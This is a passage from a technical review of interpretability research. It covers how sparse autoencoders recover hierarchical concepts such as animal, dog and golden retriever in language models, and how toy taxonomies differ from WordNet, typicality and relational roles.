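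Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained plain SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the dictionary vectors in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger SAE. Between SAEs trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of the vectors matched, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard way to find the main directions of variation. An absorbed parent latent can keep its vector while it stops firing on some child concepts, so matching vectors don't rule out absorption. When the researchers compared firing strengths instead, 60% to 66% of the latents still had matches.

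They also used three labelled hierarchies, based on spelling, geography and biological species. At every level, the average F1 was highest with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. In the spelling hierarchy, a parent disappeared and returned. For each pair of opening letters, the table gives the share of inputs on which the main latent for an initial "a" fired.

| Latents in the SAE | ah | ab | ap | as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
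| 512 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

The researchers also raised the quota of active latents from 32 in the smallest SAEs to 128 in the largest. When they gave the smaller SAEs the larger quota, the dip disappeared. The quota therefore seems to matter more than dictionary size, and nobody knows the right quota for a real model. It is also unclear whether the results carry over to the inner layers of models that generate text.

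### Matryoshka autoencoders

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) changes the loss to encourage the autoencoder to keep the parent concept. The latents have a fixed order. The first 2,048, for example, must reconstruct the activation on their own, as must the first 6,144, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss adds up the errors of all these reconstructions.

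Suppose the innermost dictionary has a latent for animal but none for dog, and an activation is the sum of two perpendicular vectors of length 1, animal and dog. If the animal latent fires, the innermost dictionary misses only the dog vector, and its squared error is 1. If the animal latent doesn't fire, as happens under absorption, the squared error is 2. Absorption still reduces the number of active latents in the full dictionary, but it now makes the innermost dictionary's reconstruction worse.

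Bussmann and colleagues tested whether a Matryoshka SAE could recover a synthetic tree of 20 features in 20 dimensions. In a plain SAE with 20 latents, parent latents stopped firing when their children fired, but in the Matryoshka SAE they kept firing, and its dictionary vectors were close to the true directions. The researchers had tuned its sparsity to the true average number of active features, which is unknown for a language model.

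They then trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 40 active latents per token.

| | Plain SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |

Absorption fell a lot for a small loss in reconstruction, though training took about 50% longer. The absorption rate again comes from the first-letter test, which is about spelling. An example closer to a taxonomy comes from a small model trained on children's stories. A plain SAE with 300 latents had a latent for female words. In a plain SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a "Lily" latent and a general female-words latent that still fired on "Lily".

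Protecting the parent may make weak children easier to lose. Zhang and colleagues extended their loss formula to cases where the innermost dictionary already contains the parent's direction. Each child's own part then needs a separate latent, which adds a penalty of λ and reduces the error by α². With α² = 0.25 and λ = 0.3, the penalty is larger than the reduction in error, so the SAE represents only the parent. By the same formula, a plain SAE with three active children would keep them separate. Their synthetic tests showed this shift, but they call it a hypothesis because it depends on what the innermost latents learn.

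### Feature hedging

The inner dictionaries are small, and Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features together. In their simplest hierarchy, a parent feature, which we can again call animal, fires in 25% of samples, and its child, dog, fires in 5%. Both always fire at strength 1, and their directions are perpendicular. The SAE has a single latent.

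If the latent's vector is exactly the animal direction, each dog sample has a squared error of 1, which averages to 0.05 across all samples. Tilting the vector to animal + 0.24 × dog lowers the average to 0.038, because the improvement on dogs outweighs the small new error on other animals. The trained SAE's tilt was about a quarter, close to the calculated value. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't correct the tilt, because the dog component doesn't make the latent fire on more samples. When two features tended not to occur together, the latent for the first included a negative amount of the second.

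Enlarging the dictionary reduces hedging but makes absorption worse. To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and checked how far the old dictionary vectors had moved along the new ones. They found some hedging in every SAE they tried on Gemma-2-2b, including those with 65,536 latents. In another test they added one latent, which came to detect links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent whose vector lost the largest component along the new one had been detecting "rel", an HTML attribute used in such links.

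Hedging adds some of the child's direction to the parent latent's encoder, and absorption subtracts some. Chanin and colleagues therefore tried to make the two cancel by multiplying the inner dictionary's loss by a weight β. They tested this on a parent feature that fired in 25% of samples and three child features that each fired in 15% of the samples where the parent fired. With β = 0, which amounts to a plain SAE, absorption occurred. When only the inner loss acted on the parent latent, that latent hedged. At β = 0.25 the SAE was nearly perfect. However, they started training from the correct solution, so the experiment shows that training stays near that solution but not that it would get there from another starting point.

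No single weight β works when some children are more common than others. With children that fired in 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's samples, the best β was about 0.17, but even then the parent latent contained a little of the most common child and partly absorbed the rarest. Real taxonomies also have uneven frequencies, since dogs appear in text far more often than otters.

On Gemma-2-2b, Chanin and colleagues used five nested dictionaries and gave each one 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one, so the innermost had a weight of about 0.32. The resulting SAE did better than a plain SAE and an ordinary Matryoshka SAE at detecting concepts with single latents, removing one concept without damaging others, and avoiding splitting. Heavier inner weights did better on another test of concept removal, and they could not fully explain the discrepancy.

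### Child dictionaries that open with their parent

A Matryoshka SAE puts broad latents before narrow ones but doesn't record which narrow latents belong to which broad one. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) builds these links into the architecture. It starts from the geometry of Park and colleagues, in which the vector for corgi is the vector for dog plus a part that distinguishes corgis from other dogs.

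The hierarchical SAE first activates 32 top-level latents. Each top-level latent has its own small dictionary of 16 or 64 sublatents, which works in a space of only 4 or 8 dimensions. To save computation, the SAE uses this dictionary only when its top-level latent is active. When the dog latent is active, for example, its dictionary contributes one sublatent, such as corgi. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the loss also includes the error from reconstructing the input with the top level alone, with a weight of 0.1.

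Muchane and colleagues ran a small-scale test on Gemma 2-2B's unembedding vectors rather than a synthetic tree. "Chicago", for example, activated a latent for US states and its sublatent for Midwestern states. The hierarchical SAE also reconstructed activations from layer 20 better than plain SAEs with the same number of top-level latents. It had less absorption, and its absorption rose more slowly with dictionary size. The reconstruction comparison somewhat favours the hierarchical SAE, because up to 32 sublatents can be active in addition to its 32 active top-level latents.

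The top-level latents were also less tied to one language. Muchane and colleagues compared the eight strongest latents at the end of a sentence with the eight strongest at the end of its translation. For English and French, an average of 8.4 latents out of a possible 16 appeared in only one of the two sets, compared with 9.8 for a plain SAE.

But many of the learned families are not is-a families. A latent for marriage has sublatents for divorce and engagement, and a latent for the Bay Area has one for Stanford. These groupings make sense by topic, but a divorce isn't a kind of marriage. The design only requires a sublatent to be useful when its parent is active.

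### When is one latent the parent of another?

Researchers usually call one latent the parent of another if it fires on nearly all the inputs that activate the other. *Tree SAE* calls this condition activation coverage and argues that it is necessary but not sufficient, giving examples of false parents that meet it. One latent had no clear meaning but fired on 20% of all tokens, and it covered most of the narrower latents. Another fired mainly on words about time, such as "today" and "morning". It correctly covered a latent for weekdays, but it also covered one for "Republican" and "Democrat" because it fired weakly on those words.

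The paper's second criterion is that both latents must help to rebuild the child concept. The researchers train a linear classifier to detect when the child latent fires, and treat the classifier's direction as the true direction of the concept. The score for a pair is

min(child's vector · concept direction, parent's vector · concept direction)

The false child of the time latent scored low because the time vector was not very similar to the direction for party names. Similarity alone isn't enough either. For a latent that fired on "Monday", a latent for number prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" was closer to the concept direction than the time latent was, but the prefix latent failed on coverage.

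The second criterion can also reject a real parent. If animal and dog are perpendicular and always have the same strength, the direction that best separates dogs from everything else, including other animals, is the dog direction alone. The animal vector then scores 0, even though every dog activation contains it. The criterion therefore works better for a model in which a child's direction overlaps with its parent's than for most of the synthetic data used to test SAEs.

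The SAE in the paper enforces coverage by letting a latent fire only if its assigned parent does. A Matryoshka-like loss, in which each layer of the tree adds to the reconstruction from the layers above, encourages the second criterion. During training, the method periodically moves unused child latents to parents that fire on inputs with large remaining reconstruction errors.

The tests used layer 5 of GPT-2 small, with about 24,600 latents. The tree-shaped SAE did about as well as a Matryoshka SAE on absorption and splitting, and reconstructed activations better. More of its parent–child pairs met both criteria than those of any other design, even when the researchers picked the pairs by coverage instead of taking them from the tree. Some pairs in the tree still failed the second criterion, and the design left more latents unused than other SAEs.

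### Choosing latents one at a time

In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) changed the encoder but kept the same loss. A plain encoder computes the strengths of all the latents in one pass. Theirs uses matching pursuit, an older algorithm that picks the latent whose vector best fits the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the process on what is left.

Matching pursuit helps when sibling concepts overlap but different levels are perpendicular. For example, let animal be (1, 0, 0), dog (0, 1, 0) and cat (0, 0.6, 0.8), and let the activation be (2, 1, 0), which is two units of animal and one of dog. Computing all the dot products in one pass gives 2 for animal, 1 for dog and a false reading of 0.6 for cat. Matching pursuit picks animal first and subtracts it, which leaves (0, 1, 0). It then picks dog and subtracts it, which leaves zero, so cat is never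 picked.

On a synthetic tree with this kind of overlap, only the matching-pursuit SAE preserved both the similarity among siblings and the separation between levels. Plain and Matryoshka SAEs did not preserve both. The larger experiments in *From Flat to Hierarchical* used vision models and models that combine images with text.

Results on a language model were much less favourable. In *Tree SAE*'s comparison on GPT-2 small, matching pursuit gave the best reconstruction of all the designs but did worse than a plain SAE on absorption and splitting. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same combination of good reconstruction and poor features in their synthetic benchmark.

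The selection rule may be part of the reason. If an activation is the sum of animal and dog, each at strength 1, a separate latent for either concept has a dot product of 1 with the activation, while a joint latent along animal + dog has a dot product of 1.41. The encoder therefore picks the joint latent first whenever the dictionary contains it. The levels of the synthetic tree were perpendicular, as the method assumes, so a good result there is weak evidence that the method will work on other data.

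### Is a built-in tree evidence of a tree in the model?

An SAE that requires a parent for each child will produce parent–child pairs from any activations, even those of an untrained network, so perfect coverage is not evidence about the model. The second criterion in *Tree SAE* is more informative because a pair can fail it, although the training loss makes passing more likely. A Matryoshka SAE assigns no parents, but its loss would probably place common features in the innermost dictionary even if the data had no hierarchy.

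Plain SAEs avoid this problem because their design doesn't link latents to one another. Peng and colleagues searched their largest SAE for one of the embedding models and found 114,762 parent–child pairs, including a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns. They identified pairs by checking which latents fired together, so some may be false in the ways that *Tree SAE* describes. Dorrell, who required strict nesting, found no pairs in an SAE for GPT-2 small. The count evidently depends on the SAE and the definition of a pair as well as on the model.

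Families with randomly swapped children give a better comparison. In the WordNet analysis by Zhang and colleagues, the real families gave a stronger result on both main measures than any of the 500 random versions. A third measure did not clearly separate real families from random ones, so the control can expose a weak result. The random families didn't fully match the real ones in word frequency or similarity of spelling, so these differences could also help explain the results.

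The same idea would work for SAEs with a built-in tree. Researchers could train one version that learns each child's parent and another with parents assigned at random, keeping the number of active latents equal. If the first reconstructs new activations clearly better, the activations have some structure that the random tree lacks. Synthetic data with independent features would provide a second control, since a reliable method should find few convincing parent-child pairs there.

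A method could pass both controls by finding nested topics, such as Stanford within the Bay Area, rather than kinds of things. To show that its tree contains kinds, researchers would have to compare it with is-a links not used to build it, such as those in WordNet.

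## What do toy taxonomies leave out?

WordNet's is-a links are a good standard for checking whether a method has placed dogs among the mammals. But a language model also has to handle how big dogs are, which of them are pets and which animal bit which, and is-a links don't record any of that. Synthetic trees leave this information out by design, and studies of real words filter out much of it.

### A thousand animals and fifty attributes

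Lucius Bushnaq, a co-author of the experiments on meaningless categories, gives an example in which shared properties undermine the idea that a model has a single list of features. A hypothetical language model has a direction for each of 1,000 animals, but these directions all lie in a space of only 50 dimensions, whose axes are attributes such as furriness, size and tail length. Each animal is a mixture of these attributes, as in an attribute code.

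Some of the model's circuits, which are small parts of its computation, use the animal directions, for example to look up a fact about elephants. Others use the attributes, and one might use furriness to predict that an animal in the room will be a problem for people with allergies. The size direction might also represent the size of houses and economies.

A version with two attributes shows the problem. Let size be (1, 0), furriness (0, 1) and bear (0.8, 0.6). The activation for a bear is 1 unit of bear, but it is also 0.8 units of size plus 0.6 units of furriness. Each description is complete, so adding them together gives (1.6, 1.2), which is twice the activation. A dictionary can hold all three vectors if it halves their strengths:

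0.5 × bear + 0.4 × size + 0.3 × furriness = (0.8, 0.6)

However, the circuits read strengths of 1, 0.8 and 0.6, and none of these numbers appears in the dictionary. A researcher tracing the bear circuit's inputs would find that half of its signal seems to come from bear and half from size and furriness.

Bushnaq concludes that a model's features need not form a dictionary for its activations, even if each feature is a direction. A circuit that reads size has a thousand small connections if the dictionary is made of animals, while a lookup about elephants has fifty connections if it is made of attributes.

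An SAE would probably learn a latent for each animal rather than for each attribute. If an animal's vector has length 1 and draws equally on 50 perpendicular attributes, each attribute has a strength of about 0.14, and the strengths add up to about 7. A single animal latent would have a strength of 1, so the usual sparsity penalty would be much lower. The SAE would then have no latent for an attribute such as size, even though the model uses it.

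Other researchers objected that such a model has no separate notion of an elephant. In the model, the attributes are the real features, and "elephant" is just a name for a common combination of them. The model therefore can't represent an elephant with an arbitrary set of attributes, or distinguish a tiny, furry, pink elephant without a trunk from a rabbit with the same attributes.

One critic imagined further training that teaches the model how many points animals' names score in Scrabble. A new circuit might then detect elephants as "grey and big and high-scoring", while the old circuit for "afraid of mice" would still detect them as "grey and big". The two circuits would share no elephant component, though they would in a model with a separate label for elephants.

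Bushnaq accepts that this model can't represent an elephant without its usual attributes, but points out that it can add "tiny" to "elephant". Circuits that store facts about elephants would still respond, with interference of about 0.14 from the extra attribute. The elephant direction differs from other mixtures of attributes because particular circuits read it, so a description that leaves it out makes those circuits hard to understand. As for the Scrabble case, any model's direction for elephants might shift during further training.

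He also offers a version in which each animal has a random label in 50 further dimensions. Labels and attributes together can then describe every activation. But a circuit that reads the whole elephant vector still uses both the attributes and the label, so the double description remains. This answers the objection about separate notions, though the example is still hypothetical. Researchers could check whether a real model has such labels by looking for a component that stays the same in texts about unusual elephants, then testing whether the model needs it to recall facts about elephants.

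A nested sum can have the same problem. One circuit might read the whole vector for golden retriever, e1 + e2 + e3 + e4, while another reads only the mammal part, e2. A dictionary of whole concepts then suits the first circuit, and a dictionary of parts suits the second. The synthetic benchmarks generate their data from a single list of directions, so there is one correct dictionary for every SAE to find, but there may not be one for a language model.

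### Properties that cross branches

In *A Critique of Pure Hierarchy*, McClelland, Sadeghi and Saxe argue that no single hierarchy captures what people know about a set of animals. They use people's ratings of how well each of 85 properties applies to each of 50 mammals. A standard clustering method turns the ratings into a plausible tree that places the weasel among small mammals such as the rat and the squirrel. But the weasel is almost as similar to the fox and some other predators. The weasel can have only one place in the tree, so it can't be close to both groups.

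Clustering produces a tree even from data that aren't tree-structured. To show this, McClelland and colleagues compare two small datasets, each describing two mammals and two birds. In one, a mammal and a bird are predators and the other two animals are prey. In the other, one property separates the two mammals and a different property separates the two birds. Clustering gives the same tree for both datasets.

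The singular value decomposition, which splits a table into modes, tells them apart. With the animals in the order mammal, mammal, bird, bird, the patterns below the split between mammals and birds are

shared property: (1, −1, 1, −1)
separate properties: (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1)

In a related analysis of the 50 mammals, the strongest contrasts were between aquatic and land animals, predators and prey, and large and small animals. The killer whale and the blue whale are both aquatic, but they lie near opposite ends of the contrast between predators and prey. A fourth contrast combined having hands, walking on two legs and living in trees. It mainly picked out the primates, so unlike the other three, it corresponded to a branch of the taxonomy.

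People also use these crossing properties when they reason. In experiments by Glick, described by McClelland and colleagues, people learned that one animal has an invented biological property and judged whether other animals have it. An earlier study had found that a tree predicted such judgements better than the animals' overall similarity did. The tree predicted them much less accurately when Glick chose animals such as the rat, the fox and the weasel. People also judged a mammal and a bird to be more similar if they were alike in size or ferocity.

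A language model that has learned to judge animals as people do would need some way to represent size and ferocity across branches of the taxonomy. A good match between its vectors and the taxonomy wouldn't rule out such a representation, because the mammal ratings also match a tree fairly well.

### How far is WordNet from a tree?

NLTK's *Sample usage for wordnet* shows that "dog" has two parents in WordNet, canine and domestic animal. In NLTK's list of ancestors, the route through canine and mammal takes seven links to reach animal, while the route through domestic animal takes two. The shorter route doesn't pass through mammal, so a program that followed only that route would not identify dogs as mammals.

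The other end of the chain is longer than it looks too. ConceptNet, a public database that includes WordNet's links, has the intermediate levels. ConceptNet's *curly coated retriever* places that breed directly under retriever, and golden retriever has the same position in WordNet. According to ConceptNet's *sporting dog*, a retriever is a sporting dog and a sporting dog is a hunting dog, which ConceptNet's *dog* lists as a type of dog. The full path is

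golden retriever → retriever → sporting dog → hunting dog → dog

In a fuller taxonomy, four links separate golden retriever from dog. Golden retriever is 11 links from animal by the longer route and 6 by the shorter one, compared with 3 in the simple chain of animal, mammal, dog and golden retriever. The levels also follow different principles, since "canine" and "carnivore" come from biology, while "hunting dog" and "domestic animal" describe what people do with the animals.

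"Dog" and "cat", the usual example of siblings, don't have the same parent in WordNet. Their closest shared ancestor is "carnivore", two levels up. "Puppy" has two parents, "dog" and "pup", and the path up from "pup" goes through "young mammal" and "young" to "animal". WordNet thus represents being young, an attribute that applies across branches, as another set of is-a links.

The nested sum becomes more complicated when a concept has two parents. Suppose dog falls under both canine, e1 + e2 + e5, and domestic animal, e1 + e6, where e1 is the animal part and e2 the mammal part. Adding the two parents gives 2e1 + e2 + e5 + e6, which counts the animal part twice. The vector for dog can include each part once, but it is then no longer one parent plus something found only in dogs. Other domestic animals share the domestic part, e6, so it works like an attribute.

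### What researchers remove to get a tree

Nava and Wyart needed tidy trees to test their theorems in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. They dropped WordNet names containing hyphens, digits or more than one word, and kept only words that are a single token in Gemma's vocabulary, which left 17,566 nouns. To remove ambiguity, they checked how often each word occurs in each of its meanings, chose the word most specific to each meaning, and dropped meanings without a clear choice. That left 11,735 pairs of a word and a meaning, or about one in seven of WordNet's noun concepts.

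A concept with several parents kept only the one that put it furthest from the top of the hierarchy, so "dog" stays under "canine" and loses its link to "domestic animal". Each remaining word was attached to its nearest remaining ancestor. "Golden retriever", "sporting dog" and "hunting dog" disappear because they have more than one word, so "retriever", if it survives the other filters, becomes a direct child of "dog".

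The main tests then used only binary trees, so a sampled tree includes only two kinds of a concept that has twenty. The filters probably don't create the basic pattern that the theory relies on, because Nava and Wyart found that words appear together less often the farther apart they are in both the original WordNet graph and the simplified tree. But their tests of the vectors apply to common, single-token words with a fairly clear meaning.

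Park and colleagues also needed single-token words and gave each concept one parent, but their word lists allow ambiguity. They put a word on a concept's list if any of its meanings falls under that concept. "Dog" can also mean a man, so by this rule it belongs on the lists for both animal and person. The predictions for both concepts then apply to its single unembedding vector. Ambiguous words like this may account for some of the scatter around the predicted projections.

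In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata and colleagues allowed multi-word names but gave every item a single parent and removed the links that a model got wrong. For Llama 3.1 8B, this filter reduced the organisms at the lowest level from 461 to 389 and the groups above them from 87 to 48. It may have removed unusual animals and obscure groups, the cases where a conflict between taxonomy and similarity would be easiest to see.

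Their five domains also mix several relations. A dolphin is a kind of mammal, but Tokyo is part of Japan, and Lionel Messi is an individual soccer player, not a kind of soccer player. All three relations can form chains, but they support different conclusions. Dogs are warm-blooded because mammals are, but Tokyo does not have Japan's population. WordNet separates such relations, recording a dog's membership in the genus Canis and in a pack separately from its is-a links.

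Sakata and colleagues also tried a single map from child to parent for all domains and levels, estimated from examples that mixed all of these relations. In Llama 3.1 8B, it still identified 66% of parents correctly, compared with 75% for separate maps. Steering success fell further, from 56% to 36%. Success at reading parents from activations may therefore reflect a general ability to find the group that something belongs to, rather than one specific to is-a relations.

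### Is a penguin as much a bird as a robin?

In a taxonomy, something either belongs to a category or doesn't, but people's categories are less strict. In the 1970s, Eleanor Rosch asked people to rate how good an example of its category each item was, and they rated robins as typical birds. Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg found that membership itself can be a matter of degree, so it may be unclear whether a plaster counts as clothing.

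The magnitude theorem doesn't allow for differences between members of a category, such as robins and penguins. Park and colleagues expect real projections to scatter a little, but without the kind of pattern there would be if robins consistently had larger projections on the bird vector than penguins.

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 language models with the classic ratings, which cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. When they grouped the items by their vectors, the groups matched people's categories moderately well. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the average score was about 0.45 for the vectors that models assign to words before any processing and about 0.55 in each model's best layer.

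The typicality test correlated people's ratings with the cosine between the vectors for each item and the name of its category, such as "robin" and "bird". With the unprocessed word vectors, the correlation was 0.38 for BERT but below 0.15 for most models that generate text. Older methods such as word2vec scored about 0.25 to 0.40. The layers that best separated the categories reflected typicality even less than the unprocessed vectors did.

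Shani and colleagues conclude that language models capture the boundaries of categories but not their internal structure. The low correlations don't directly test the theorem's prediction that typicality has no effect. The theorem concerns the dot product with a vector estimated from all the words in a category, while the correlations use the cosine with the single word "bird", which is probably a noisier measure. Two words with the same dot product can also have different cosines if their vectors differ in length. The higher correlations for word2vec fit the statistical explanation better, since that explanation predicts an effect of typicality.

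Other evidence suggests that models do have some information about typicality. *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier studies generally found typicality effects in language models, and stronger ones in models that combine text with images. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) used 187 everyday categories in Italian to test whether models could pick the more typical of two items, such as a glass tumbler over a shot glass. The models were less reliable in categories for which people had named many examples.

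*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used vectors from LLaMA3-70B to predict people's ratings for 52 category-feature pairs. A taxonomy alone could not supply these ratings, because they are a matter of degree and a feature such as size applies across many branches. The unprocessed word vectors that Shani and colleagues studied may be a poor place to look for this kind of knowledge.

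Synthetic trees leave out typicality. In SynthSAEBench, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, a feature's strength varies between samples, but the benchmark doesn't make "bird" weaker when its child is "penguin" than when it is "robin". An SAE that sets weak readings to zero might work well on this data and still miss atypical birds in a language model.

### Dog bites man

An is-a chain also can't test whether a network represents who did what. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same concepts, so a network that only adds up a vector for each concept represents both sentences identically. This problem doesn't arise with a golden retriever, because it is a dog, a mammal and an animal all at once, with no roles to assign.

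Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, survey ways to preserve such roles. One method transforms each vector according to its role before adding:

r = Ax + By

A sentence such as "dog bites man" can be represented as Ax + By, where x is the vector for the biter, y is the vector for the one bitten, and A and B are two fixed matrices. In the simplest case, A puts the biter in the first two coordinates and B puts the one bitten in the last two. If dog is (1, 0) and man is (0, 1), "dog bites man" becomes (1, 0, 0, 1) and "man bites dog" becomes (0, 1, 1, 0). Without the matrices, both sentences would be (1, 1). Two random rotations of a high-dimensional space can replace the separate coordinates, because they also make the vectors for the two roles almost perpendicular.

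If a network works this way, an SAE would learn two latents for "dog", one for each role. Wattenberg and Viégas call these echo features. The whole taxonomy would appear twice, with dog-as-biter under animal-as-biter and dog-as-victim under animal-as-victim. Rotations preserve lengths and angles, so each copy would have the same right angles as the original. A researcher who found one copy could measure its geometry correctly without noticing the other.

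Steering with one copy could also fail. A vector that detects dogs in either role is a sum of the two copies, but changing the model's answer about the biter might require only one of them. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest this is one reason the best vector for predicting a model's behaviour sometimes differs from the best one for changing it.

The same matrices can also represent the tree structure of a sentence. If a phrase has two parts, c1 and c2, its vector can be M1c1 + M2c2, and applying this rule repeatedly gives a vector for the whole sentence. Each parent then contains its children, which is the reverse of a nested sum, where the child contains its parent. Results about one kind of tree therefore don't carry over to the other.

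A network may also store a relation across several tokens, so no single activation contains it. Wattenberg and Viégas leave open how closely their simplified mechanisms match real networks, though they think echo features are plausible in transformers.

SynthSAEBench leaves out cases where sibling features fire together. This is reasonable for a single animal, which can't be both a dog and a cat. But an activation can carry information about a whole sentence, and many sentences mention both.

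### Which results carry over to language models?

A method that fails on toy data probably needs repair before researchers rely on it for real concepts, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue for their benchmark. Absorption, for example, occurs both in toy data and in SAEs trained on language models. But a failure on toy data predicts failure on a language model only if SAEs face the same difficulty there. This is doubtful for Plascencia's SAEs, which failed with unusually many active latents.

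Success on a toy taxonomy is weak evidence that a method will work on a real model. The SAE based on matching pursuit preserved the geometry of a synthetic tree better than the alternatives, but it had more absorption than a plain SAE on GPT-2 small. Even recovering every feature in a synthetic tree doesn't show that a method can handle a concept with two parents, a size direction that several branches share, or two animals in different roles.

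Experiments on filtered WordNet words use a real model, but their results may not extend to words the filters removed, such as "golden retriever". A poor match with WordNet's tree also doesn't show that a model has failed to learn how dogs and mammals are related, because its vectors may group dogs with other domestic animals, which is a correct grouping too.

Researchers could make synthetic data more realistic by adding these complications one at a time. They could give some features two parents, let a size feature fire on every branch, make "bird" weaker for penguins, or allow a dog and a cat in the same sample. If a method worked on the plain tree but failed after one of these changes, they would know which assumption the method depends on and could check whether language models satisfy that assumption.
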